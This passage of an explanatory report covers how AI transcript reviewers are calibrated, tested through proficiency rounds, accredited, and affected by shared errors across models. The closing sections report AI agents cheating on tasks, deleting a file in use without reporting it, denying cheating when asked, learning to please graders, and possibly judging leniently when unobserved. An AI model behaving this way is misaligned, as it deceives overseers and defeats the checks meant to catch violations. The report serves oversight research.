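| PPI++, separate calibrations | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared calibration made a wrong answer much worse, and its interval did not indicate a problem. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the judge's *J* did not differ detectably between them, yet the shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

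These judges were poor, and a good reviewer would distort the results less, but the same reversal can happen with the transcript reviewer. Suppose the company upgrades its coding agent, and the new agent explains its actions less. The reviewer's sensitivity on the new transcripts drops to 0.60, and its specificity rises to 0.97 because there is less text to misread. The new agent breaks the rule in 5% of runs, which is worse than before, but the reviewer flags only 5.85% of runs. With the old calibration, the formula converts that to an estimate of 1.0%, so the upgrade looks like a large improvement on the earlier 3.5%.

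*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found that the correction stays accurate when the true violation rate differs between calibration and use, but tested this only with the judge's error rates held fixed. Prediction-powered inference failed the same test, because a calibration sample with a different violation rate biases its estimate. The correction therefore suits a company that calibrates on planted violations, provided the reviewer handles them like real ones. Prediction-powered inference suits a company that draws a fresh random sample from each new set of runs, in which case changes in the reviewer's error rates don't matter.

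An AI assessor's error rates change with the material it assesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared people with two GPT models as graders of customer service calls. On a measure of how safely the agent handled irreversible actions, people's average scores in one set-up were 5.5 to 6.1 times the models' for telecoms calls, but only 1.4 to 1.8 times for retail calls. A correction calculated from the retail calls would leave most of the telecoms gap in place. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges reported to agree closely with people did little better than chance when the type of output changed.

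A company can reduce the risk by calibrating separately for long and short transcripts, or for each version of the agent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an estimation method that allows for such differences. But splitting the data leaves fewer reference cases in each group, so each group's error rates become less certain.

### How many known violations it takes

Some claims concern the reviewer itself, such as that it misses fewer than 1% of violations. The simplest test is to give it known violations and require it to catch every one. If it missed 1%, the chance of catching *n* in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So 299 catches without a miss show, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 catches without a miss.

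If the reviewer misses a violation, the company can't discard that case. A test that allows one miss needs 473 violations to support the 1% claim, and the company should decide which test to run before it starts. A reviewer that misses 0.5% of violations meets the requirement comfortably but has only a 22% chance of catching all 299.

Real violations are so scarce that the company would probably have to plant most of the 299, as researchers do in auditing games. The planted cases have to differ from one another, because ten scenarios each reused 30 times with different names are closer to ten tests than to 300.

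A limit on the reviewer's overall error rate can't replace this test. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge gives a verdict only when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the case to people. The confidence threshold is set to keep the error rate among its verdicts below a chosen limit. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but a reviewer could meet such a limit without catching any violations. If 3.5% of runs contain a violation, a reviewer that passed every run would be wrong only 3.5% of the time, which is within a 5% limit.

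### Where the reference verdicts come from

All these calculations treat the reference verdicts as correct, but experts disagree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators graded each of 1,994 answers against a supplied correct answer. They first had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. People deciding whether an agent broke a rule have no correct answer to compare with, so they may well agree less.

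Annotators can disagree even when they are only counting. Singh and colleagues had three annotators count how many turns an agent took to recover from a speech recognition error. In one set of telecoms calls, their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9.

A few disputed transcripts can substantially change the estimated violation rate. In the calibration set above, the reviewer flagged 20 of the 400 clean transcripts. Suppose the experts had disagreed about eight of these before settling on "clean", perhaps because the agent guessed "admin" as a password. If they had settled on "violation" instead, the specificity would be 0.97 rather than 0.95, and the estimated violation rate would be 5.6% rather than 3.5%. The same error arises if the experts simply overlook eight violations that the reviewer catches, because the reviewer's correct flags then count as false alarms.

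Leaving out disputed cases makes the reviewer look better. If it catches 76 of 80 obvious violations and 10 of 20 disputed ones, its sensitivity is 0.95 on the obvious cases but 0.86 on the full set. Real transcripts will contain both kinds. Majority voting keeps the disputed cases but hides how close the vote was. Singh and colleagues sent conversations with high disagreement to a fourth, senior annotator, which produces a decision but makes one person's judgement the reference.

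Feng and colleagues suggest that future methods may have to treat the correct verdict itself as unknown and estimate it. For now, a company can more simply calculate the violation rate twice, counting every disputed transcript first as clean and then as a violation. If the safety case holds up either way, the dispute doesn't matter. Otherwise, the company needs a clearer rule about what counts as using a password that nobody gave the agent, which further calibration can't provide.

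## Accrediting the laboratories that use AI assessors

A company can calibrate its transcript reviewer carefully and still fail to convince a regulator, who has no access to the coding agent and cannot repeat the work. Similarly, people who drink tap water can't measure the lead in it, so they rely on a laboratory, and they have reason to do so if an independent body has examined how the laboratory works. Accreditation gives outsiders grounds to believe that a laboratory usually gets results of a certain kind right, although it does not confirm any single result.

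### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. About 65,000 testing laboratories hold accreditation to it, according to *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (2024). The table applies its main requirements to a water laboratory and to one that uses the transcript reviewer:

| Requirement | Testing water for lead | Reviewing transcripts for password violations |
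|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | The water company cannot influence the result | The agent's developer cannot press for clean verdicts |
| Competent staff | Chemists who have shown that they can run the test | People who can judge a transcript themselves and recognise an odd verdict |
| Validated method | Evidence that the method works on tap water, not only on pure solutions | Evidence that the reviewer works on this agent's transcripts, not only on planted violations |
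| Calibrated equipment | Checks against solutions of known lead content | Checks of the exact model and prompt against reference cases |
| Stated uncertainty | 10 micrograms per litre, give or take 1 | Violations in 3.5% of runs, give or take 3.2 points |
| Records | Enough detail to retrace each result | The transcripts, the verdicts and the configuration that produced them |
| Scope | Lead in drinking water, by a named method | One rule, one kind of agent, one kind of transcript |

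Outsiders most often overlook the last row. *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), which the American standards institute NIST issued to Alaska's state metrology laboratory, attests "technical competence for a defined scope" and refers to a list of specific services. A laboratory with an excellent lead test may be very bad at finding bacteria. Similarly, accreditation for the password rule would be no reason to trust a laboratory's verdicts on whether an agent deceives its users.

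A developer's own testing team could apply for accreditation, but it would have to show that the managers who want to release the agent have no influence over the verdicts.

### Accreditation bodies and mutual recognition

Britain has one national accreditation body, UKAS, and Germany has DAkkS. The United States has several, including IAS, ANAB and NVLAP, which is part of NIST. Assessors from these bodies visit the laboratory being accredited, watch staff carry out tests and trace results back through the records.

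Accreditation bodies also assess one another. UKAS's *International recognition and the global accreditation network* describes how this works. Every four years, a team of more than ten evaluators from several countries spends at least a week on site and checks UKAS against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. UKAS passed in November 2024, and its next full evaluation is due in November 2028. The regional group that oversees this, European Accreditation, goes through a similar evaluation every four years. (Whether a circle of peers is a good enough place for the checking to stop is a separate question.)

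Accreditation bodies that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, under which each treats results from laboratories accredited by the others as equivalent to results from laboratories it accredits itself. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run the worldwide arrangement in place of two older organisations, ILAC and IAF. Its letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), includes a model clause for laws and contracts that require accredited results.

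DAkkS points out that the arrangement leads to mutual recognition only where a law or a contract refers to it. A government that wanted to accept foreign laboratories' reviews of AI transcripts would have to write that into its rules, and accreditation bodies would first need an accreditation scope that covers such reviews.

### Scoring laboratories against a known answer

A visit shows whether a laboratory works properly, but not whether its answers are right. Proficiency testing checks the answers. An organiser sends the same item to many laboratories, each tests it in its usual way, and the organiser scores each result by its distance from the known or agreed value. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers, and ISO 17034 for producers of reference materials. APAC, the Asia-Pacific accreditation group, lists both standards among those its recognition arrangement covers (APAC,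 2022).

The usual score is the z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the round

The organiser normally sets the standard deviation in advance, based on how much variation is acceptable for the purpose. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and at 3 or beyond the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

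Suppose five laboratories receive water with 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre, and the standard deviation is 0.8:

| Laboratory | Result | z-score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4 | 0.5 | Satisfactory |
| B | 9.2 | −1.0 | Satisfactory |
| C | 11.9 | 2.4 | Warning |
| D | 7.2 | −3.5 | Action needed |
| E | 10.1 | 0.1 | Satisfactory |

The organiser knows the value here because it added the lead itself. When it can't know the value, it often uses the participants' consensus, such as the median, which is riskier. If four laboratories share a fault and report 8.0, while the fifth correctly reports 10.0, the median is 8.0 and the fifth gets a warning, with a z-score of 2.5.

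### A round for AI assessors

To test transcript reviewers, the organiser could prepare 400 transcripts, 100 with a planted password violation and 300 clean. Each laboratory would run its own reviewer, with its own model and prompt, and return a verdict on every transcript.

The organiser then needs a standard to score against. Suppose it expects a competent laboratory to catch 90 of the violations and pass 285 of the clean transcripts. A laboratory performing exactly at that level would vary by chance from one round to the next, with a standard deviation of 3.0 for violations caught and about 3.8 for clean transcripts passed. These figures can serve as the denominators:

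| Laboratory | Violations caught | z-score | Clean transcripts passed | z-score | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 91 | 0.3 | 288 | 0.8 | 103 |
| Q | 80 | −3.3 | 280 | −1.3 | 100 |
| R | 97 | 2.3 | 261 | −6.4 | 136 |

If the organiser scored only the total number of flags, laboratory Q would look perfect, because its 20 false alarms offset the 20 violations it missed. Laboratory R catches the most violations but flags 13% of clean transcripts. The organiser therefore has to score missed violations and false alarms separately. It should also act only on negative scores. A reading for lead can be wrong by being too high or too low, but catching more violations than expected is not a fault.

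One good round is weak evidence, because a reviewer that catches only 80% of violations will still stay above −3 in about 36% of rounds. The chance that it does so in two consecutive rounds with fresh transcripts is about 13%.

A round for tools that review safety arguments would be harder to run. The organiser could send out unpublished safety cases, some sound and some with planted faults. The laboratories would return written objections rather than yes-or-no verdicts, so someone would have to decide which objections match a planted fault. Some objections would also identify real faults that the organiser hadn't noticed. A panel of experts could judge the objections without knowing which laboratory had sent them, and add any new faults it confirmed to the answer key.

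Safety cases also take so long to prepare that each round would contain few faults. If a round has 20 faults and the organiser expects laboratories to catch 16, a laboratory's score passes −3 only if it catches 10 or fewer. The organiser would need to combine the results of several rounds to detect a smaller shortfall.

### Keeping the items secret

Transcripts from a test round can end up in a later model's training data along with their correct verdicts. This problem doesn't arise when chemists test water for lead, because they use up each sample and knowing its lead content doesn't help with the next one.

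The leak could happen during the round itself, since a laboratory that rents its model sends every test item to the provider. UKAS and DAkkS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) addresses a similar risk for client data, and mentions processing data locally and safeguards to stop a provider from training on it. The organiser could include the same conditions in the rules. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which neither side can see the other's secrets. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted enclaves for evaluating AI models.

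Test items will leak sooner or later, so the organiser also has to replace them. After each round, it could retire and release most of them so that laboratories can learn from their mistakes, and hold back a few to use again. Suppose a reviewer catches 48 of 50 violations in the reused transcripts but only 40 of 50 in the new ones. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The new transcripts might be harder, which the organiser can check by running an older model whose training ended before either set existed. If that model does equally well on both sets, a leak becomes the more likely explanation.

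Laboratories can also cheat without any leak. Four hundred transcripts are few enough for staff to read by hand, so a laboratory could submit human verdicts as its AI reviewer's. Disguising the items as ordinary work, for example by having a cooperative client mix them in with its own transcripts, prevents the laboratory from giving them special treatment.

### What accreditation covers today

Some accredited testing of AI already exists, but its scope is narrow. Biometric Update's *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing* reports that NVLAP accredited a laboratory to test, under ISO/IEC 19795-10, whether biometric systems such as face recognition work equally well for different groups of people. This kind of testing suits accreditation because the organiser can know whether two photographs show the same person.

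ANAB (2025) accredits NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies rather than testing laboratories. In June 2025, ANAB widened the accreditation's scope to include standards on industrial, robotic and agricultural technology.

Much of the recent activity concerns ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Certification bodies audit companies against this standard, and UKAS ran a pilot to accredit those bodies, with seven in the first tranche and 12 in the second. In November 2025, BSI (2025), the British standards company, announced that it was the first to gain UKAS accreditation for this work. It said that the rush of firms advertising AI audits raised questions of a "wild west". ISO/IEC 42006, also published in 2025, adds requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate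 shows that a company has suitable procedures, but the company could still be using a transcript reviewer that misses half of all violations.

Governments have begun to select testers directly. Singapore announced a scheme to accredit them on 18 May 2026 because businesses had no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* requires firms that test generative AI applications to show technical competence in the specific tests they offer, sound finances and enough capacity. Accreditation lasts 12 months. The foundation states that accreditation does not guarantee that an AI system is safe and does not cover changes to the system after the test. The foundation expected to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026.

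In the United States, the states have acted first. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law of September 2026 under which the state recognises organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods for evaluating AI. Developers do not have to hire one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five such organisations. Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028.

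None of these schemes is specifically for AI assessors. The closest is from CREST, an industry body for cybersecurity firms, which accredits companies that use AI in penetration testing (attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses). CREST announced the scheme on 28 July (Simpson, 2026), and *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ten firms had gained accreditation by early September. The scheme covers governance, transparency and oversight, and is meant to assure clients that firms use AI in what CREST calls a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". CREST's announcement does not mention a test of how many weaknesses the AI misses. In August, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reported on a separate CREST standard for firms that test the security of AI systems.

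### AI tools inside accredited laboratories

UKAS has also explained what its existing rules mean for any accredited body that adopts an AI tool. UKAS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025) adds no new requirements, but read together the existing ones are demanding. A laboratory that brought in the transcript reviewer should:

- tell UKAS about it as early as possible;
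- validate it before use, as extensively as the application requires;
- work out the effect of any change, and validate the reviewer again if the change affects the original validation;
- monitor the verdicts and record them so that trends show up;
- publish how it uses the reviewer and how it checked that the reviewer was suitable.

If an AI reviewer's verdicts become questionable, the laboratory should take the reviewer out of service and check how the fault affected earlier results. If necessary, it should tell clients and recall the work. A laboratory might therefore have to withdraw reports it has already issued because of an unannounced model update.

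In their joint 2026 bulletin, UKAS and DAkkS sort AI tools by how heavily the laboratory relies on them. Administrative tools, such as a program that translates internal emails, carry the lowest risk. Tools that advise people or support their decisions need rigorous validation, competent staff and protection against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The third category is delegating decisions to AI, and the two bodies prohibit laboratories from delegating the final decision on whether something meets its requirements.

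In the password example, the reviewer could therefore judge all 1,000 transcripts, as long as a person decided whether the agent had met the requirement. This division is clear in principle, but a person who sees only a total of 786 clean verdicts has very little basis for a separate decision, so the evidence for it still depends almost entirely on the reviewer's error rates. The bulletin calls for validation but sets no limits on those rates.

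### Whether AI testing is ready for accreditation

The British government considered accreditation as a way to improve the AI assurance market but concluded that the market was not yet mature enough. Its 2025 roadmap says that few suitable standards exist and that firms' services vary too widely for general requirements. It also warns that certifying these firms' methods could imply a consensus that does not exist and make the methods harder to update. The government chose to build a profession of AI assurers first. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that a group began working on this in June with BCS, the chartered institute for IT.

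The objection is a serious one, because a laboratory with trained staff and immaculate records can still faithfully follow a bad method, and accreditation would then make a meaningless number look credible. Research on auditing AI is also at an early stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI components work together, found that over 66% were concepts or proposals, and that more than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

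Other fields, however, began comparing laboratories before their methods were settled. In the 1940s, Belk and Sunderman sent identical samples to hospital laboratories across Pennsylvania and found more unsatisfactory results than satisfactory ones. Regular comparisons later became part of clinical chemistry. Computer security is a closer parallel, because there is no reference sample for how secure a product is. Laboratories in that field evaluate products against a shared framework, the Common Criteria, and ISO/IEC (2021) supplemented ISO/IEC 17025 with competence requirements for these laboratories.

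That precedent also shows that the approach can be slow. The British roadmap cites a survey in which Common Criteria certification took an average of six months to a year, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

On balance, the objection holds against accrediting laboratories for "AI safety testing" in general, but not for a narrow test. People can agree on the correct verdict for most password transcripts, and a laboratory can leave the disputed kinds out of its scope or report them separately. A proficiency round does not need an agreed method, since each laboratory uses its own and the scores show which ones work. Shared methods can come later, and Singapore has proposed a standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says it would make results easier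 to reproduce and compare.

Unlike in chemistry, where a good method for measuring lead stays good because lead behaves the same way every year, a new coding agent can make an AI assessor's validation worthless within months. A visit every year or so would therefore not be enough. Rounds for AI assessors would have to take place several times a year, using transcripts from current agents, and a laboratory's accreditation would have to lapse if it stopped taking part.

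Organisers could start these rounds now, before anyone accredits the participants. This is somewhat urgent because Illinois will require audits from 2028. If no results exist by then, developers and regulators will have to choose auditors by their credentials and paperwork. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an accreditation programme in which organisations could qualify based on certified staff and quality management systems. An organisation could have both without ever having shown that its AI assessor catches a planted violation.

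## Shared errors and errors that are not accidental

A transcript reviewer can do well in every proficiency round and still provide less protection than the company would expect from its scores. A second reviewer added as a safeguard may miss the same violations as the first. A reviewer may also treat real transcripts differently from test transcripts, in which case its scores don't measure how well it reviews real ones.

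### Independent people, methods and errors

Two checks can be independent in their people, their methods or their errors. People are independent if they work separately and have no stake in each other's results. Methods are independent if the checks work in different ways or from different information. For example, one check might be a reviewer that reads transcripts, and the other a decoy password that sets off an alarm when used. Errors are independent if knowing that one check missed a fault doesn't change how likely it is that the other missed it.

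Rules can ensure that people and methods are independent. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts such rules from a standard for verifying critical systems. In its scheme, an AI agent that checks a program does not see the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. The writing agent cannot start, configure or stop the checker, and the checker's objective does not depend on the writer's success. These rules are sensible, but they do not guarantee independent errors, which a company needs before it can multiply two miss rates together.

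Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of violations. Out of 1,000 violations, the first misses 100. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, so together they miss 1%. If the second misses 60 of the 100, together they miss 6%. The second reviewer's own score is 90% in both cases, because when it misses 60 of those 100, it misses only 40 of the other 900.

Reviewers can make the same errors without copying each other. Suppose every reviewer catches the same five in six violations, but the rest are hard, and each reviewer has a separate 60% chance of missing each one. Each reviewer then misses 10% of violations overall, and two reviewers together miss 6% (one sixth of 0.6 × 0.6). Adding a third reviewer of the same kind would reduce the joint miss rate only to 3.6%, whereas three reviewers with independent errors would miss 0.1%.

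When reviewers share errors, the overlap in their findings also gives too low an estimate of what both missed. In the worse case, each reviewer catches 900 violations, and 860 of these are the same, so together they find 940. If their errors were independent, the second reviewer's catch rate on the first one's 900 (860 in 900, or 95.6%) would also be its catch rate overall, which implies about 942 violations in total. The company would therefore conclude that about two remain, when there are actually 60.

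### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, running the versions side by side and taking the majority output. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

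Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked separately, using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and none failed on as many as 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. That total is about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates.

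The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always with limited precision. About half of all the faults affected more than one program. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that compilers and ordinary testing remove unusual mistakes, so those that survive tend to be ones other people make too. Qualification tests could have the same effect on AI reviewers by rejecting models with unusual faults and keeping those with common ones.

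Proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had limited their original conclusion to the program they studied and had said that N-version programming might still help, though less than the theory predicted.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents from several vendors, writing in three programming languages (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. The most common shared mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points,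 which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different vendors made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because voting could not correct the failures that at least two members shared.

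### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably match more often than that. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

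These percentages apply only to cases where both models are wrong. A company with two reviewers needs to know how often both are wrong. If both wrongly pass a transcript, they have by definition given the same wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that comes closer. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would. For yes-or-no verdicts without stated probabilities, it works out as:

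similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the earlier example, the two reviewers that jointly miss 6% of violations jointly catch 86%, so they agree on 92%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82%. Their similarity score is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 0 would mean independence.

In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Across 130 models, mistakes also became more alike as accuracy rose.

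Kim and colleagues explain that a judge without an answer key accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The bias can therefore arise without the judge being loyal to its own answers or even recognizing them, and using a different model as the judge removes only part of the bias. A transcript reviewer might likewise accept an agent's reason for using a password because it finds the same reason convincing. This may partly explain Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work.

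Both studies used exam questions and models that are now old, so their figures do not measure how similar two current reviewers are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found shared errors, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It compares these with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

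### What diversity buys

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and simulated majority votes among groups of five. They then calculated how much of the improvement possible under independence each kind of group achieved:

| What varied within the group | Share of possible gain if all five were the same in this respect | Share if they were mixed |
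|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Combining different models helped most, while varying the prompts hardly helped. If reviewing works like programming, a company that runs one model twice with different instructions gains little from the second run. Failures were also more similar on extreme inputs, where a second review would be most useful. The best pair of models reached 97% reliability, compared with 98% for the best single model.

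That last result applies to majority votes. If a company acts on a flag from either of two reviewers, adding the second cannot reduce sensitivity, although the company will have more false alarms to read.

Changing the information a verifier receives may help it catch more faults than changing the model's provider. In an experiment by Sion and April, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote programs and tests for them. The researchers planted 46 faults in three small services, and the agent's own tests caught an average of 85.1%. A verifier that used the same model but started afresh, without the first agent's reasoning, caught 95.4%. A verifier based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught only 85.1%. Because the experiment compared only one pair of models, it is unclear whether changing the provider didn't help or GPT-5.5 was worse at the task.

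The same-model verifier wrote some tests from the specification alone and others after seeing the code. The two sets of tests found partly different faults, even though one model wrote both. Of the 220 detections over five runs, 27 came only from the tests written without the code, and seven came only from the tests written with it.

The experiment also had a shared error unrelated to the models. The software that ran the verifiers' tests could not handle one common type, so 282 tests appeared to fail on every program, including correct ones. Similarly, if two transcript reviewers from different providers read records from the same recording software and it leaves out a login, both will miss it.

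It is hard for customers to choose AI tools trained on different data because they usually cannot inspect the data. Buying from different companies is a poor substitute. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

A check that uses no AI is the most promising complement to a transcript reviewer. For example, a decoy password triggers an alarm when the agent uses it, however reasonable the agent's explanation sounds. Decoys miss violations for different reasons than the reviewer does, mainly that the agent never came across one. Even so, the company should not assume that the two checks' errors are independent, because both will detect little if the agent rarely uses stray passwords.

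The company has to test the pair as if it were one tool, by giving both reviewers the same known violations and counting those that both miss. Twenty-nine catches in a row show, at 95% confidence, that a reviewer misses fewer than 10% of violations. Multiplying two such results gives a joint miss rate below 1%, but only if the reviewers' misses are independent. Showing that rate directly takes 299 violations with no joint miss, as it would for a single reviewer. Without those tests, the company is relying on the assumption of independence in place of 270 test cases. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment could justify that assumption for the failure rates that aviation demands of its most critical software.

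### When test behaviour may not match behaviour in use

The discussion so far has assumed that every missed violation is an accident, and tool qualification assumes the same. A conventional checker runs the same code in a test as in use, so its test results carry over if the inputs are similar. A language model can pick up signs that it is being tested, and its training may have rewarded something other than correct verdicts, so it may miss violations in use that it would report in a test.

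Most of the recent evidence concerns AI agents doing tasks, not models reviewing transcripts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

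Cheating rates vary so widely between models that a company could reasonably consider them when it chooses a model for its reviewer. But a low rate on Gray Swan's scenarios doesn't show that a model will review transcripts honestly.

The rate also depends on the test conditions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that strict instructions reduced the cheating rate across 22 models on hacking tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four of the models cheated more under some of the instructions not to cheat. A rate measured under one prompt may therefore not hold under another.

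The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates between 9.1% and 14.1% for several models, based on 475 runs per model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that they described cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI says that "cheating" here need not imply an intention to deceive, and that some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

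AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and checked it against examples people had identified by hand. Those examples cannot include cheating that people also overlook, and AISI rightly treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

Training is one possible explanation for this behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. If a developer trains a transcript reviewer by rewarding verdicts that human graders accept, the reviewer could likewise learn to predict what graders will accept. On reference cases, it would look the same as a reviewer that judges correctly. The two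 would differ only where the graders are wrong, or where the reviewer has reason to expect that nobody will check its verdict.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes tests designed to tempt the model to sabotage safety monitoring, which is closer to the temptation an assessor would face. The model did not sabotage the monitoring, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is reassuring about the situations Google tried, as long as the model did not recognise them as tests.

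Models that try to game a test are not always good at it. In a test by Apollo Research, a model was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples where it tried to work out what the researchers were measuring, according to the trade publication Forkast.

### Why reference cases cannot rule out selective errors

If a tool makes no errors in *n* trials, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, provided the trials are independent, the sampling assumptions hold and the configuration stays fixed (Tan, 2026, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*). For a tool that catches 299 out of 299 violations, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%.

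That limit covers accidental errors, whatever causes them. If the reviewer tends to miss violations in long transcripts, a random sample contains the usual proportion of long transcripts, so the score reflects those misses.

A selective error depends on something other than what the agent did, such as who built the agent, what will follow from the verdict or whether anyone is likely to check it. If a reviewer is careful in tests and lenient in use, 299 catches limit its miss rate in tests but not in use. Even 3,000 catches would only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

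Selective errors can also do harm when the limit holds, because the missed violations may be the most damaging ones. If 0.5% of violations give the agent access to customers' payment details, a reviewer that passes all of those and catches everything else still meets a requirement to miss no more than 1%. Planted violations would reveal the problem only if they included that kind.

A judge can make selective errors without scheming. If it favours models like itself, for example, its errors depend on whose work it reads. Running a second copy of the same model doesn't protect against this, because whatever leads one copy to pass a transcript will probably lead the other to pass it too. A reviewer from another provider may therefore help more against selective errors than against accidental ones, although nobody seems to have measured this.

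### What a claim of good faith would need

The company can define good faith in a way it can partly test, even though it cannot see a reviewer's intentions. A reviewer acts in good faith if its verdict depends only on the rule and what the agent did.

One test is to change a fact that should not matter, such as the name of the agent's developer or the supposed consequences of a violation, and leave the rest of the transcript alone. Anthropic did something similar when it told Claude models that Claude had written a transcript. This kind of test needs no reference verdict, because if the verdict changes, one of the two is wrong. The company should also rerun identical copies to see how often the verdict changes by chance. If none of 300 randomly chosen pairs produces a change, the true rate for that fact is probably below 1%. However, people can test only the facts they think to vary.

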